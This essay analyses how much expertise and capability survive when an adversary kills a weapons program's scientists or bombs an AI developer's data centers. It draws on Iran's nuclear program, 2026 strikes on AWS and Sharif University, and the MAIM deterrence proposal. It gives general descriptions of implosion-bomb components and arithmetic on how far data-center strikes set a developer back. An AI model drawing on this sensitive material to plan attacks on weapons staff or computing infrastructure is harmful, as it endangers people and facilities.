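The first four are part of designing an implosion bomb. Explosives surround the core and must go off at many points at once, or they will squeeze the core unevenly. The initiator then releases a burst of neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. Designers can test much of this without a nuclear explosion, but they need fast X-ray cameras, other instruments, and people who can interpret the results.

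All eleven had worked at SPND or had ties to it, and their average age was 60. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan and six had been senior managers at SPND, so Iran also lost people who knew how to run such a project.

The evidence is better for some of the men than for others. A photograph in the stolen archive shows Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, who ran the Amad Plan's diagnostics, at an X-ray test. The claim that Ahmadreza Zolfaghari could calculate the power of a nuclear explosion comes from unnamed government sources who spoke to the think tank FDD. His published papers are about subjects such as neutron transport, which civilian reactor engineers also study.

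### The archive

In the 2018 theft, Iran lost only the documents it had not copied. Al Majalla describes what Israel took as Iran's entire nuclear weapons archive, but the Institute reports that Israel destroyed another copy in a Tehran basement in 2025. If so, Iran had kept a second set or made one after the theft.

The Institute says the basement was "apparently" in SPND's headquarters. Al Majalla says only that the building may have held a copy, while Garner reports the destruction as fact. Nobody has shown that it was the last copy, and Israel has the documents it took. The archive also dates mainly from the Amad Plan, so it would not contain most of what Iran has learned since.

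Losing newer records could be more serious. The Institute thinks the weaponization sites that Israel bombed probably held sensitive data. A secret program has a reason to keep few copies of its latest results, because spies could steal any copy. But the fewer copies there are, the more easily bombing can destroy them all.

Israel learned more from the 2018 theft than Iran lost. Memos from August and September 2003 show that the Amad Plan's leaders responded to an order to shrink the program by dividing the work into an "overt" part, which they could explain as civilian or defensive research, and a "covert" part. Tehranchi told his colleagues that the number of personnel would not fall and that they should document all their work. Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist who was assassinated in 2010, said they "should not lose quality staff."

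These memos show that Iran tried to preserve both explicit and tacit knowledge more than twenty years ago. They weaken Garner's claim that, as far as anyone knows, none of the dead men's knowledge survives in writing. Written records would still leave out the men's tacit knowledge.

The archive also named people and recorded what they did. One memo lists Mansour Asgari at a 2000 meeting of the program's main technical committee, and others place Akbar Motalebizadeh and Saeed Borji at an important meeting in August 2003. The United States sanctioned all three in 2019, the year after the theft, and Israel killed them in 2025. The sequence suggests that the documents helped identify targets, but the Post's investigation says Israel drew on decades of espionage, so it may already have known about these men.

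### How many people can replace them?

An Iranian official said after the June war that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could replace the dead. Jordan and Whitlark write that thousands more may be working in Iran. Israel's first list had 100 names, and Israel estimated that fewer than forty people could put a whole weapon together. These numbers can all be right because they refer to different groups. Eleven deaths are less than 1% of a workforce of thousands, 11% of the list of 100, and more than a quarter of a group of forty.

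According to Dnevni avaz, Iran organized its program so that every key scientist had at least one deputy and worked in a group of two or three. A hypothetical example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a bomb needs ten specialties, two people have each one, and an attacker kills people at random. If the attacker kills 11% of them, the chance of losing both people in at least one specialty is also about 11%. If the attacker kills 27.5%, the chance rises to about 54%. With three people in each specialty and the same 27.5% killed, the chance of losing all three in at least one specialty is about 19%.

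Israel did not choose its targets at random. Six of the eleven knew about explosives, so that specialty probably lost a disproportionate number of its experts. But losing everyone in one specialty does not end a program if a scientist from a neighboring field can learn it. The example mainly shows that a small difference in the number of deputies matters a great deal, and outsiders do not know that number.

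A research group can recover from the loss of one scientist if his colleagues keep working, but it can run short of people if they are killed too. Shahriari had written papers on neutron physics with Zolfaghari, Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Amir Hossein Feghhi. All three remained active in the field after his death in 2010, but Israel killed them in June 2025. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the eleven had taught, said that filling the gap would take time but that the university could do it.

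Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expects the replacements to be less qualified but to "get the job done eventually." He says blueprints will be around and the next generation of doctoral students can work from them. Ten of the eleven scientists killed held university posts, so they had trained many possible successors. Most were old enough that Iran would have had to replace them within about ten years anyway. The killings meant that Iran lost them sooner, along with whatever the older men had not yet taught.

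Iran's efforts to protect the surviving scientists may further harm training. It has moved many of them and their families into guarded villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities with people who have no connection to the nuclear program. Experts in hiding can still work, but they will find it harder to recruit and train students. The survivors' expertise may also differ from that of the scientists who were killed. Ronen Solomon, an Israeli analyst, told the Telegraph that the dead had concentrated on warhead design, while those who remain work on fitting warheads to missiles.

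### Weaponization needs few experts, enrichment many

Israel's campaign of killing scientists and seizing documents is better suited to disrupting weaponization than enrichment. A small team can design a bomb, so a few deaths can remove much of the team's experience. Enrichment skills are spread across an industry of people who make rotors, build cascades, handle uranium gas and repair machines. Killing Ahmadi Roshan in 2012 removed one manager at Natanz, but four years later Iran had enough centrifuges to put thousands into storage under the nuclear deal.

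The Institute for Science and International Security's accounts of how many of the dead scientists worked on centrifuges are not entirely consistent. Its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*, from June 2025, stated that many of them had ties to SPND "and the centrifuge program." Its study three weeks later found that only two of the eleven had worked on centrifuges, both on theory. Another had published work on feeding uranium gas into cascades.

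CSIS argues that enrichment and conversion also depend on unwritten experience, so the killings could slow the production of material too. It is right about the experience, as Iran's early failures with centrifuges showed. But the killings would seriously set back enrichment only if the dead included many of the people with that experience, and the known names suggest that they did not.

Some analysts think that even weaponization depends less on rare experts than Israel assumes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear arsenal, says that once a state has the material, "the rest is reasonably well-known." Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris thinks Iran's uranium and accumulated knowledge would be enough for a gun-type bomb, the simple kind South Africa built. Garner thinks the deaths matter least for such a weapon, which Iran could deliver by ship or truck. A gun-type bomb uses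 much more uranium than an implosion bomb, but it needs no implosion system and therefore few of the skills the eleven men had. The killings have therefore probably done the most damage to Iran's chances of building a compact warhead for a missile.

### Will the survivors refuse?

Zarka said that people whom Iran asks to join a future weapons program "will think twice about it." This is plausible, because a scientist who sees colleagues die at home has good reason to prefer other work. But Danny Citrinowicz, the former Israeli intelligence officer, told the Telegraph that the remaining experts had seen what happened to their colleagues and were still determined to support the government. Jordan and Whitlark write that a government can also turn dead scientists into martyrs and win support for the program. Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026), which honors scientists and academics who died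 in both wars, is one such attempt, though it does not show that Iranians were persuaded.

Israel's account of the next nine months suggests that fear did not stop the work. On March 3, 2026, its military announced a strike on a partly underground complex at Min Zadai, near Tehran, where it said nuclear scientists were developing key weapon components, according to The Jerusalem Post. FDD (2026) reports that Israel had tracked scientists there, and that the Israeli military said Iran began moving weapons-related equipment to the site after the June war. If this is true, some scientists resumed or continued the work despite killings and threats. But Israel was also justifying an attack, and nobody outside the two governments can confirm what the scientists were doing.

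Fear could still reduce the number of recruits or make them less productive. A program that suspects informers has to check its staff, restrict what they tell each other and sometimes arrest them. Iran's program lost another nuclear scientist when the government hanged Rouzbeh Vadi on charges of giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues.

### How much delay?

Zarka claimed that the June killings alone had set Iran back "by quite a number of years." American intelligence estimates imply a much shorter delay. Before the June war, US agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Afterward they thought it would take nine months to a year. The difference is three to nine months, and it reflects the bombing of the plants as well as the killing of the scientists. The estimate had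 not changed by May 2026, despite the deaths of Jabal Amelian and Fouladvand.

The Institute disputes that estimate. Vilches Arguello reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that the Institute's May 2026 assessment gives Iran a low chance of completing a weapon even within one to two years, because the country has lost equipment and personnel as well as facilities. Grajewski thinks Iran could theoretically build one in that time if the war stopped.

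Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The American figure is a length of time, while the Institute also considers how likely the attempt is to fail. Albright says the killings have made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. An inexperienced team might finish on schedule and produce a dud, and an estimate in months would not include that risk. The killings could also delay the design work without lengthening the total time, if recovering the uranium or building new cascades takes longer than replacing the designers.

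Earlier cases do not settle whether killing scientists can destroy know-how. Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop another state's weapons program. They conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to end it, and that they could increase a government's desire for the bomb. But the effect of the attacks is hard to isolate, because governments tend to attack the programs that worry them most and usually combine the attacks with sabotage or sanctions. Little in the record resembles June 2025, when Israel killed many experts at once while bombing the places where they worked.

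Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Fox News that Iran will appoint new managers and scientists, but that the dead officials' experience "will be hard to replace" and the full effect on weaponization "remains unclear." He noted that it is easier to count the dead and the damaged buildings than to judge what Iran can still do. Losing that experience would not necessarily cause a long delay, since a program can manage without some of its best people if the task is simple enough or the government is patient.

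### Help from abroad, and experts for sale

A state that loses experts may look for others abroad. Al Majalla reports that Iranian scientists linked to SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutes in 2024, seeking laser technology for simulating an implosion. The visits came before Israel killed the eleven scientists, at least three of whom had earned doctorates in Russia. Their deaths give Iran a stronger reason to seek foreign help but leave it with fewer people who have the contacts to arrange it.

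Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that if Iran's government collapses or loses control, its nuclear scientists may sell their skills to other states or armed groups. Killing scientists reduces the number who could sell, but the survivors may be more willing to sell if the war leaves them frightened and unpaid. Their skills would be much more useful to a state that has nuclear material but no weapon designers than to an armed group, which has no way of enriching uranium.

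### Law and morality

The laws of war protect civilians from deliberate attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that scientists in the armed forces lack this protection, whatever their duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards a civilian scientist's work as indirect participation, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor*, so a professor who helps design a weapon would normally remain protected.

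Whether each man was a legitimate target therefore depends largely on his status. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber was reportedly a senior officer of the Revolutionary Guards, while some others appear in public records mainly as academics. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers the scientists legitimate targets because Iran's government calls for Israel's elimination and they were helping it build the means to carry that out. Laurie Blank, a specialist in the laws of war at Emory University, said in June 2025 that outsiders did not know enough about the men's work to decide.

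The attacks also hurt many people who had no part in that work. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists. One strike killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another hit Seddighi Saber's home while he was out and killed his 17-year-old son. The Jerusalem Post reported that he came back for the mourning ceremony and that a second strike killed him and 15 civilians, four of them minors.

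Defenders of the campaign can argue that a nuclear bomb would kill far more people, but that argument could justify killing almost any physicist, because almost any physicist might one day help to build one. Podvig asked whether Israel would kill physics students next. Zarka replied that Israel distinguishes between people who know physics and people who build weapons, but the Israeli source who spoke to Salem and Shalev said the targets included possible successors. Garner, who supports the campaign, accepts that other states will eventually use it as a precedent for attacks on American and Israeli scientists.

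### Removing experts without killing them

Governments have also tried to separate scientists from weapons programs by moving them, employing them or persuading them to defect. In the 1990s, a speaker at a Washington Institute policy forum proposed making the departure of several dozen key scientists and their families a condition for lifting sanctions on Iraq. The speaker called nuclear know-how Iraq's most important remaining asset and predicted that their departure would set its program back for years, more than any other measure would.

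The proposal to relocate Iraq's scientists relied on the same assumption as Israel's killings, that a few dozen people out of thousands mattered most. It was more humane, and it would have let inspectors question the scientists freely. But it needed Saddam Hussein's consent at a time when he was trying to keep his experts together, and it could have amounted to forced exile for scientists who wanted to stay. Iraq did not rebuild its program even though most of the scientists remained, so relocation turned out not to be needed to prevent it.

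Offering weapons scientists paid civilian work makes sense when their government has lost interest in the weapons or can no longer pay them. The American programs for former Soviet weapons scientists began in such a situation. The United States offered similar work to Iraqis after the 2003 invasion, when Saddam's government could no longer hire them but others still might. Garner writes that the Soviet programs moved thousands of scientists into civilian jobs and calls them "a proven template" for Iran, but he cites no evaluation. The number of scientists employed would not prove that the programs worked, since many of them might never have sold their skills anyway. An evaluation would have to compare how many scientists in the programs went on to work for foreign weapons programs with how many similar scientists did so without receiving any money.

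The former Soviet scientist who taught Iranians about detonators was probably Vyacheslav Danilenko, who lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002, when the American programs had already begun. The Institute reports that he helped the Amad Plan with key weapon components and trained Borji in making detonators and using explosive chambers. Borji later ran an explosives research center, so Danilenko's skills stayed in Iran long after he left.

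Experts can defect without their government's consent. Defection removes them from the program and can also reveal what the program has done. Iraq disclosed much more about its nuclear work after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. Before the June war, Shay Khatiri argued in the Middle East Forum article *Is It True That Iran’s Nuclear Knowledge Can’t Be Bombed Away?* that Iranian scientists should have to "defect or die." Garner would offer scientists now in hiding a way out, because they know how their predecessors died.

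The threat of being killed makes an offer of safety more attractive but also harder to accept. Iran now guards its scientists closely, and a scientist who contacts a foreign intelligence service risks being hanged, as Vadi was. He would also have to get his family out, and trust an offer from the government that killed his colleagues or from one of its allies. A state's offer of safety is less credible if it has recently been trying to kill him.

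## What would survive the destruction of AI data centers?

The behavior of a large AI model depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts these numbers until its predictions improve. This takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. The developer then saves the finished numbers, called the model weights, in a file. The developer can load that file onto other chips and use the model to answer questions, write software or do research.

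A developer that loses its data centers is in some ways like a state that loses its enrichment plants. Both have lost their most expensive machines, but most of the people who ran them are alive. The developer may also still have the file containing its model's weights.

### The same inventory

The five stocks of a nuclear program have close counterparts at an AI developer:

| Stock | Can it be copied? | Can it be hidden? | Can it be replaced? |
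|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | No | Not at large scale | Yes, with money, builders and electricity |
| Chips | No | In small numbers | Only from a few manufacturers |
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Yes | From any copy, otherwise only by training again |
| Code and training data | Yes | Yes | Public text mostly, private data often not |
| Staff | No, successors need training | Yes, one by one | Slowly |

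Data centers are as exposed as any reactor. They are massive and hard to hide, and their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). They are also hard to improvise. According to Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the newest AI servers need much more electricity than older ones and often need liquid cooling, so a developer could not simply move its surviving chips into an ordinary server hall.

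Chips account for much of the cost of an AI data center, which Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts at $50 billion or more for each gigawatt of capacity. A single chip is small enough to carry, so a developer could hide a few hundred, but tens of thousands working together draw so much power and produce so much heat that they are difficult to conceal. Most countries depend on foreign suppliers to replace chips, as Iraq and Libya did for centrifuge parts.

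Code takes up little space. Training data takes more, but 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads) come to about 80 terabytes of text, which a few dozen ordinary drives could hold. A developer could collect much of this text again from the internet. It would have more trouble replacing records of its own users or examples it paid experts to write.

### A file that fits on a drive

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2.1 terabytes, which fits on one large drive or a few ordinary ones. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send the file to another country in about half an hour, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about two days. To resume training where it stopped, the developer would also need some of the records the training software keeps, which might bring the total to 15 terabytes.

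Destroying the weights therefore means finding every copy. A developer that serves users from several data centers already has copies in all of them, and a single drive in a safe would preserve the weights even if an attack destroyed every other copy. The developer's fear of theft is the attacker's main advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for states to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and the obvious way to do this is to keep few copies in few places. Iran faced the same choice between protecting its weapons records from theft and protecting them from destruction. But a developer that expects an attack can encrypt a spare copy and store the key separately, which costs almost nothing.

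### Weights without chips

To use weights stored on a drive, the developer has to load them into the memory of working chips, and the number of chips it needs depends on what it wants to do.

Running one copy of the model takes very few chips. Clancy and Naugle describe a standard cabinet that holds 32 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cabinet has about 2.56 terabytes, enough for the 2.1-terabyte model and some working space. Such a cabinet could run in a well-powered workshop. Newer chips have more memory, so the model would need fewer of them.

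Training a model is much harder than running it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use, while running the model takes about two. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip usefully performs 400 trillion calculations a second, the 32 chips that can run the model would need about 15 years to train it, while 10,000 chips would need about 17 days.

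Running many copies can take more chips than training did. If one cabinet of 32 chips produces 10,000 tokens a second and each conversation uses 20 tokens a second, the cabinet can handle 500 conversations at once. A million simultaneous conversations would then take 2,000 cabinets, or 64,000 chips.

| Task for the example model | H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Run one copy | 32 |
| Train it in 17 days | 10,000 |
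| Hold a million conversations at once | 64,000 |

Real models show a similar gap. Meta reported training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s and being able to run it on 16. The largest training runs have since grown much larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, some 80 times as many as the example. The cabinet would need more than a thousand years to do that many.

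A strike that destroyed 99% of a developer's chips would thus greatly delay its next model but do little to take away its present one. The developer could still use its best model for its most important work, such as military planning or finding flaws in an enemy's software. But it could serve only a small fraction of its customers, and training a better model would take about a hundred times as long.

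### Are weights like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks et al. compare AI chips to uranium, because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track. A model's weights are more like uranium that a state has already enriched. Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium took years of centrifuge work to produce, and a file of weights takes thousands of chips months to produce. The owner of either can lose most of its machines and still use the result with the few that are left.

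Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied. An inspector who watches enriched uranium leave Iran knows that Iran no longer has it, but one who watches a developer erase a drive learns almost nothing, because there could be a copy on another drive. A treaty could therefore remove enriched uranium much more reliably than trained models.

Weights also lose value in a way that uranium does not, because competing models keep improving. If a developer could not train for two years, its weights would be intact, but its model would probably be well behind.

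### Are they like know-how?

In another respect, weights are more like an expert's knowledge. Training gives a model abilities that nobody wrote into it, and its developers cannot fully explain how the weights produce them. Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell applies fairly well to models. Yet anyone with the weights file can copy these abilities completely in minutes, whereas a weapons designer needs about ten years to pass on part of what he knows.

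A model that can do research also differs from a blueprint, such as the centrifuge drawings Mahdi Obeidi buried in Iraq, because it can help engineers apply the knowledge it contains. After a strike, it could write software for unfamiliar chips, look for ways to train with fewer chips, and help new staff learn the job.

How much research a model can do is uncertain. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That is a large increase, but Anthropic measured its own work, used its own models to make the ratings, and has a commercial reason to present its product as a capable researcher. Claude also did the work under human supervision. Its share of the progress could be smaller than 26%, since the work that people kept for themselves may have mattered more.

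Claude also relied on Anthropic's data centers to do this work. A human researcher can keep thinking about a problem after a strike, but a model can't work without chips, and the developer can't use those same chips for training while they run the model as a researcher. So a developer that relies heavily on its model for research has know-how that is very hard to destroy but easy to interrupt. If it loses 99% of its chips, most of its automated researchers stop working when it needs them most, and its human staff become more valuable again, at least until new chips arrive.

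### What AI papers leave out

AI research is better documented than bomb design ever was. Researchers publish many of their methods, and working code is an exact set of instructions, but some of the skill is still not written down.

The best evidence comes from Edward Raff, a computer scientist who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without looking at the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reported reproducing 63.5% of them. For 50 papers, he also wrote to the authors with questions. He reproduced about 85% of the results when they answered, but only about 4% when they didn't. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so the answers probably don't explain the whole difference. Still, the gap suggests that the authors knew things their papers left out.

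Large training runs also require practical skill. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model meant to roughly match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper two years earlier. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and staff adjusted the settings by hand when training became unstable. Meta published its logbook of these problems, which is unusual. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, so a newcomer could not have learned from it how to build such a model.

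When staff move between companies, they take this experience with them. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and it released a competitive small model that September. This speed seems to reflect the founders' experience, but Mistral also had investors, rented chips and a large public literature, and nobody knows how long novices would have taken with the same resources.

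DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shows how fast a skilled team can catch up from outside. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown the previous September without publishing the details of its method. Like the Soviet bomb project, DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the thing could be done. It may also have learned from a rival's experts without hiring them, since OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models.

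Judging from these cases, missing tacit knowledge seems to delay a capable AI team by months, whereas it delayed the early nuclear programs by years. This is a loose comparison, because the AI teams all had chips and the nuclear programs had to build their own plants. If it is roughly right, the survival of a developer's staff saves less time than the survival of a weapons team, because other people could learn the work sooner. In that case, killing AI researchers would also achieve less than killing weapons designers. A bombed developer whose staff survived should have no trouble with the methods it already uses. Its staff would fall behind in running very large clusters, where many faults appear only at full scale, but they could continue small experiments on whatever chips remained.

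### A fallback that anyone can download

Even if an attack destroyed every copy of a developer's weights, the developer could download a replacement, because several companies publish the weights of their models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. Nuclear programs have no equivalent public source of highly enriched uranium.

Open models limit what an attacker can gain by destroying weights. A leading developer that lost its weights could switch to an open model about four months behind its own, and a weaker developer might find one at least as good as what it lost. Even a state that had never trained a model could save the best open ones before a war and run them afterward on whatever chips it had.

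The four-month figure is an estimate of a gap that changes over time, and the gap would widen if the companies that publish their weights stopped doing so. The gap to the best unreleased model may be larger, because outsiders can't test models that a developer keeps secret. Most open releases omit the training data and part of the method, so they are more useful for running a model than for learning to build the next one, and anyone using them still has to find chips.

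### Data centers under attack

The 2026 Gulf war gave the first real evidence of what an air attack does to data centers. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organizations. Another drone damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of AWS's size.

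About a week later, a US-Israeli missile hit the digital security center of Sepah Bank in Tehran, Asia Society reported. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the region, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*. One was the Amazon site in Bahrain, which Iran hit again with a missile on July 21. Iran also threatened Stargate, a huge AI data center under construction in the UAE, but did not carry out the threat.

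AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can take over when another fails because of, say, a fire or a cut cable. In Bahrain, the damage reached more than one zone and, according to AWS, exceeded what the system could withstand.

Whether customers' data survived depended on whether they had copied it. AWS advised customers to move out of Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Those customers could keep operating elsewhere. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond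 recovery in Bahrain*. The customers who lost data could have copied it cheaply. An AI developer that kept its model weights in one region would run the same risk, and might not get several weeks' warning.

The hardware was much slower to recover. Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in September that more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and that AWS had restored only five at each. Fires, power cuts and water from firefighting had added to the damage. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but did not promise another update on Bahrain until early 2027. The continuing war may explain some of this delay, since new servers could also be hit.

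Amazon's customers could move because the company had dozens of other regions. A developer whose data centers had all been hit would still have its files but nowhere to run them, unless it could rent chips from someone else. Because of this risk, the UAE is considering spreading a major AI project over several sites and putting parts of it underground. That would protect the chips better but cost considerably more.

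### The computing center at Sharif University

The closest example of a bombed AI developer is in Tehran, where an air strike early on April 6 hit the information technology center at Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's leading engineering schools. The center housed Iran's national AI platform, which served 50 to 60 organizations and had developed more than 20 language models, mainly for Persian, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026).

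It was a small target by the standards of leading developers. Iran expected the platform to reach 400 petaflops, a measure of computing speed, in 2026. Clancy and Naugle put one cabinet of 32 H100s at 128 petaflops, so the planned platform would have equaled about three cabinets. The two figures may be for different kinds of calculation, but even 30 cabinets would be tiny compared with the clusters companies use to train their best models.

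The strike killed nobody on campus, because the university was teaching online. Sharif University of Technology (2026) said in an open letter that it had lost servers and "extensive research data accumulated over decades." It is unclear whether copies of the language models survived elsewhere. Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, replied that the country's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs," Middle East Eye reported. That was true of the professors, who were soon teaching again, but the lost data suggests that the university had kept some of its knowledge only in that building.

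The computing did not come back so quickly. Al Jazeera (2026) published satellite images that still showed the damage on June 12. When the new academic year began, the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, said it had rebuilt nothing because nobody had provided the money. Before the strike, the university had supplied AI computing to about 170 other institutions. Tajrishy said this service had stopped completely and denied that other centers had filled the gap, according to Mehr News' *حمایت فوری برای بازسازی زیرساخت پردازشی AI؛ قطع ارائه خدمات به ۱۷۰مرکز*. The university was renting minimal computing power for urgent work, at 10.5 billion tomans a month.

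Tajrishy's account of why rebuilding was slow is believable, although he was asking for money and so had a reason to stress the damage. He said officials had valued the destroyed servers at their value after years of use, but the university would have to buy new ones at current prices in foreign currency. Four banks had agreed to finance repairs at the damaged universities over up to two years. He did not mention any shortage of people who knew how to run the center.

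Those people evidently still have work. On November 29, Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) announced a new center at the university that will use AI to save energy in industry. Such a center can begin with staff, industrial partners and some rented chips, so its opening does not mean the university has replaced the chips it lost.

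## How long would losing its hardware hold an AI developer back?

Sharif University could not replace its servers because nobody would pay for them. A leading AI developer would have far more money, but an enemy might bomb its data centers just to slow it down. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states use the threat of such attacks to deter one another, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that no great power would let a rival become the only owner of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that saw a rival trying would sabotage the rival's projects, and if both sides expected this, neither would try. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert tampering and move on to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centers as a late resort.

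MAIM relies on sabotage to buy time, but Hendrycks and colleagues write only that the standoff postpones superintelligence, not for how long. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope to hold off dangerous projects "for some years," until states can agree on limits they can verify. They also compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Like Iran, a bombed developer would keep most of its experts. It could also keep using its best model if it had a spare copy of the weights, but it would lose the ability to train the next one.

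### The arithmetic of recovery

That ability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer can double its effective compute by doubling its chips or by finding methods that need half as many calculations for the same result.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Its researchers also found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, so efficiency had almost tripled each year. The efficiency estimate is much less certain, with a range from a halving every 5 months to one every 14, or from roughly a fivefold gain a year to less than a twofold one. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency is therefore a fast case, although later work by Epoch's researchers also produced estimates higher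 than this one.

Suppose a strike destroys 90% of a developer's hardware and the developer replaces none of it. Its effective compute falls to a tenth. If efficiency triples every year, the developer regains its old level after *t* years, where 3^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, recovery takes about 1.3 years.

While a bombed developer rebuilds, its rivals keep advancing. If hardware grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year. A developer that loses nine-tenths of its compute but can resume this growth at once regains its old level in ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about 10 months. It then stays 10 months behind the path it was on before the strike.

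A developer that cannot replace its chips falls further behind each year, because only its efficiency grows. It starts 10 months behind where it would have been without the strike and loses about 7 more months every year. After three years it is more than two and a half years behind, though by then it can train better models than it could before the strike.

| Hardware lost | Time to regain old level without new chips, efficiency 3x a year | The same, efficiency 6x a year | Lasting delay if normal growth resumes at once |
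|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 20 months |

Each tenfold cut in the surviving hardware adds 10 months of delay. Going from 90% destroyed to 99% therefore adds as much delay as destroying the first 90% did, so the last few sites matter a great deal to both sides. The delay is shorter when the field is moving fast, because the developer makes up the loss sooner. If hardware growth slowed to twofold a year, losing 90% would delay the developer by 15 months instead of 10.

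How much a 10-month setback matters depends on how close the competitors are. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. If so, a 10-month setback to American developers alone would leave them four months behind China. If the United States retaliated and destroyed the same share of China's hardware, it would regain its six-month lead, but both countries would be 10 months behind where they would otherwise have been.

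### Better methods take chips to find

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that efficiency keeps growing at the same rate after the strike. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a developer with a tenth of its chips can run far fewer. Some improvements also help only very large models, which the developer could no longer train. If its efficiency grew by only 50% a year, it would take 5.7 years to regain its old level without new chips.

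Other people's research would make up for some of this. The bombed developer could read published papers, study open-weight models and hire staff from competitors. A developer that was already copying the leaders would lose the least, since most of its new methods came from outside. A leader would have nobody to copy until its rivals overtook it.

The developer could also recover sooner by moving its surviving chips to training. Suppose it had used a fifth of its hardware to train its main model and the rest to serve customers and run experiments. If it lost 90% and put every surviving chip into training, it would have half of its old training capacity. With efficiency tripling each year, it could match its old training runs in about 8 months instead of 2.1 years. But it would have no chips left to earn money from customers or run experiments to improve the model further.

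A strike would do the most harm to a developer that had handed its research to AI. Automated researchers need chips, so a strike would interrupt the search for better methods as well as the training. Hendrycks and Khoja call AI research and development carried out by AI systems without human help an "intelligence recursion," and they want states to deter it above all.

The timing of an attack therefore matters. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years. Nobody has yet seen a recursion, but if those projections are right, even a 10-month interruption could decide who finishes first.

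### Where would new chips come from?

AI hardware should be easier to replace than its quantity suggests, because most of it is new. If a developer's hardware grows fivefold every year, four-fifths of it is less than a year old. The developer could replace a 90% loss in about 13 or 14 months by buying at the previous year's rate. Iran, by contrast, had built up its 20,000 centrifuges over almost two decades. New chips are also better than the ones they replace, so the developer would need fewer of them, just as Iran could replace its IR-1 centrifuges with fewer IR-6s.

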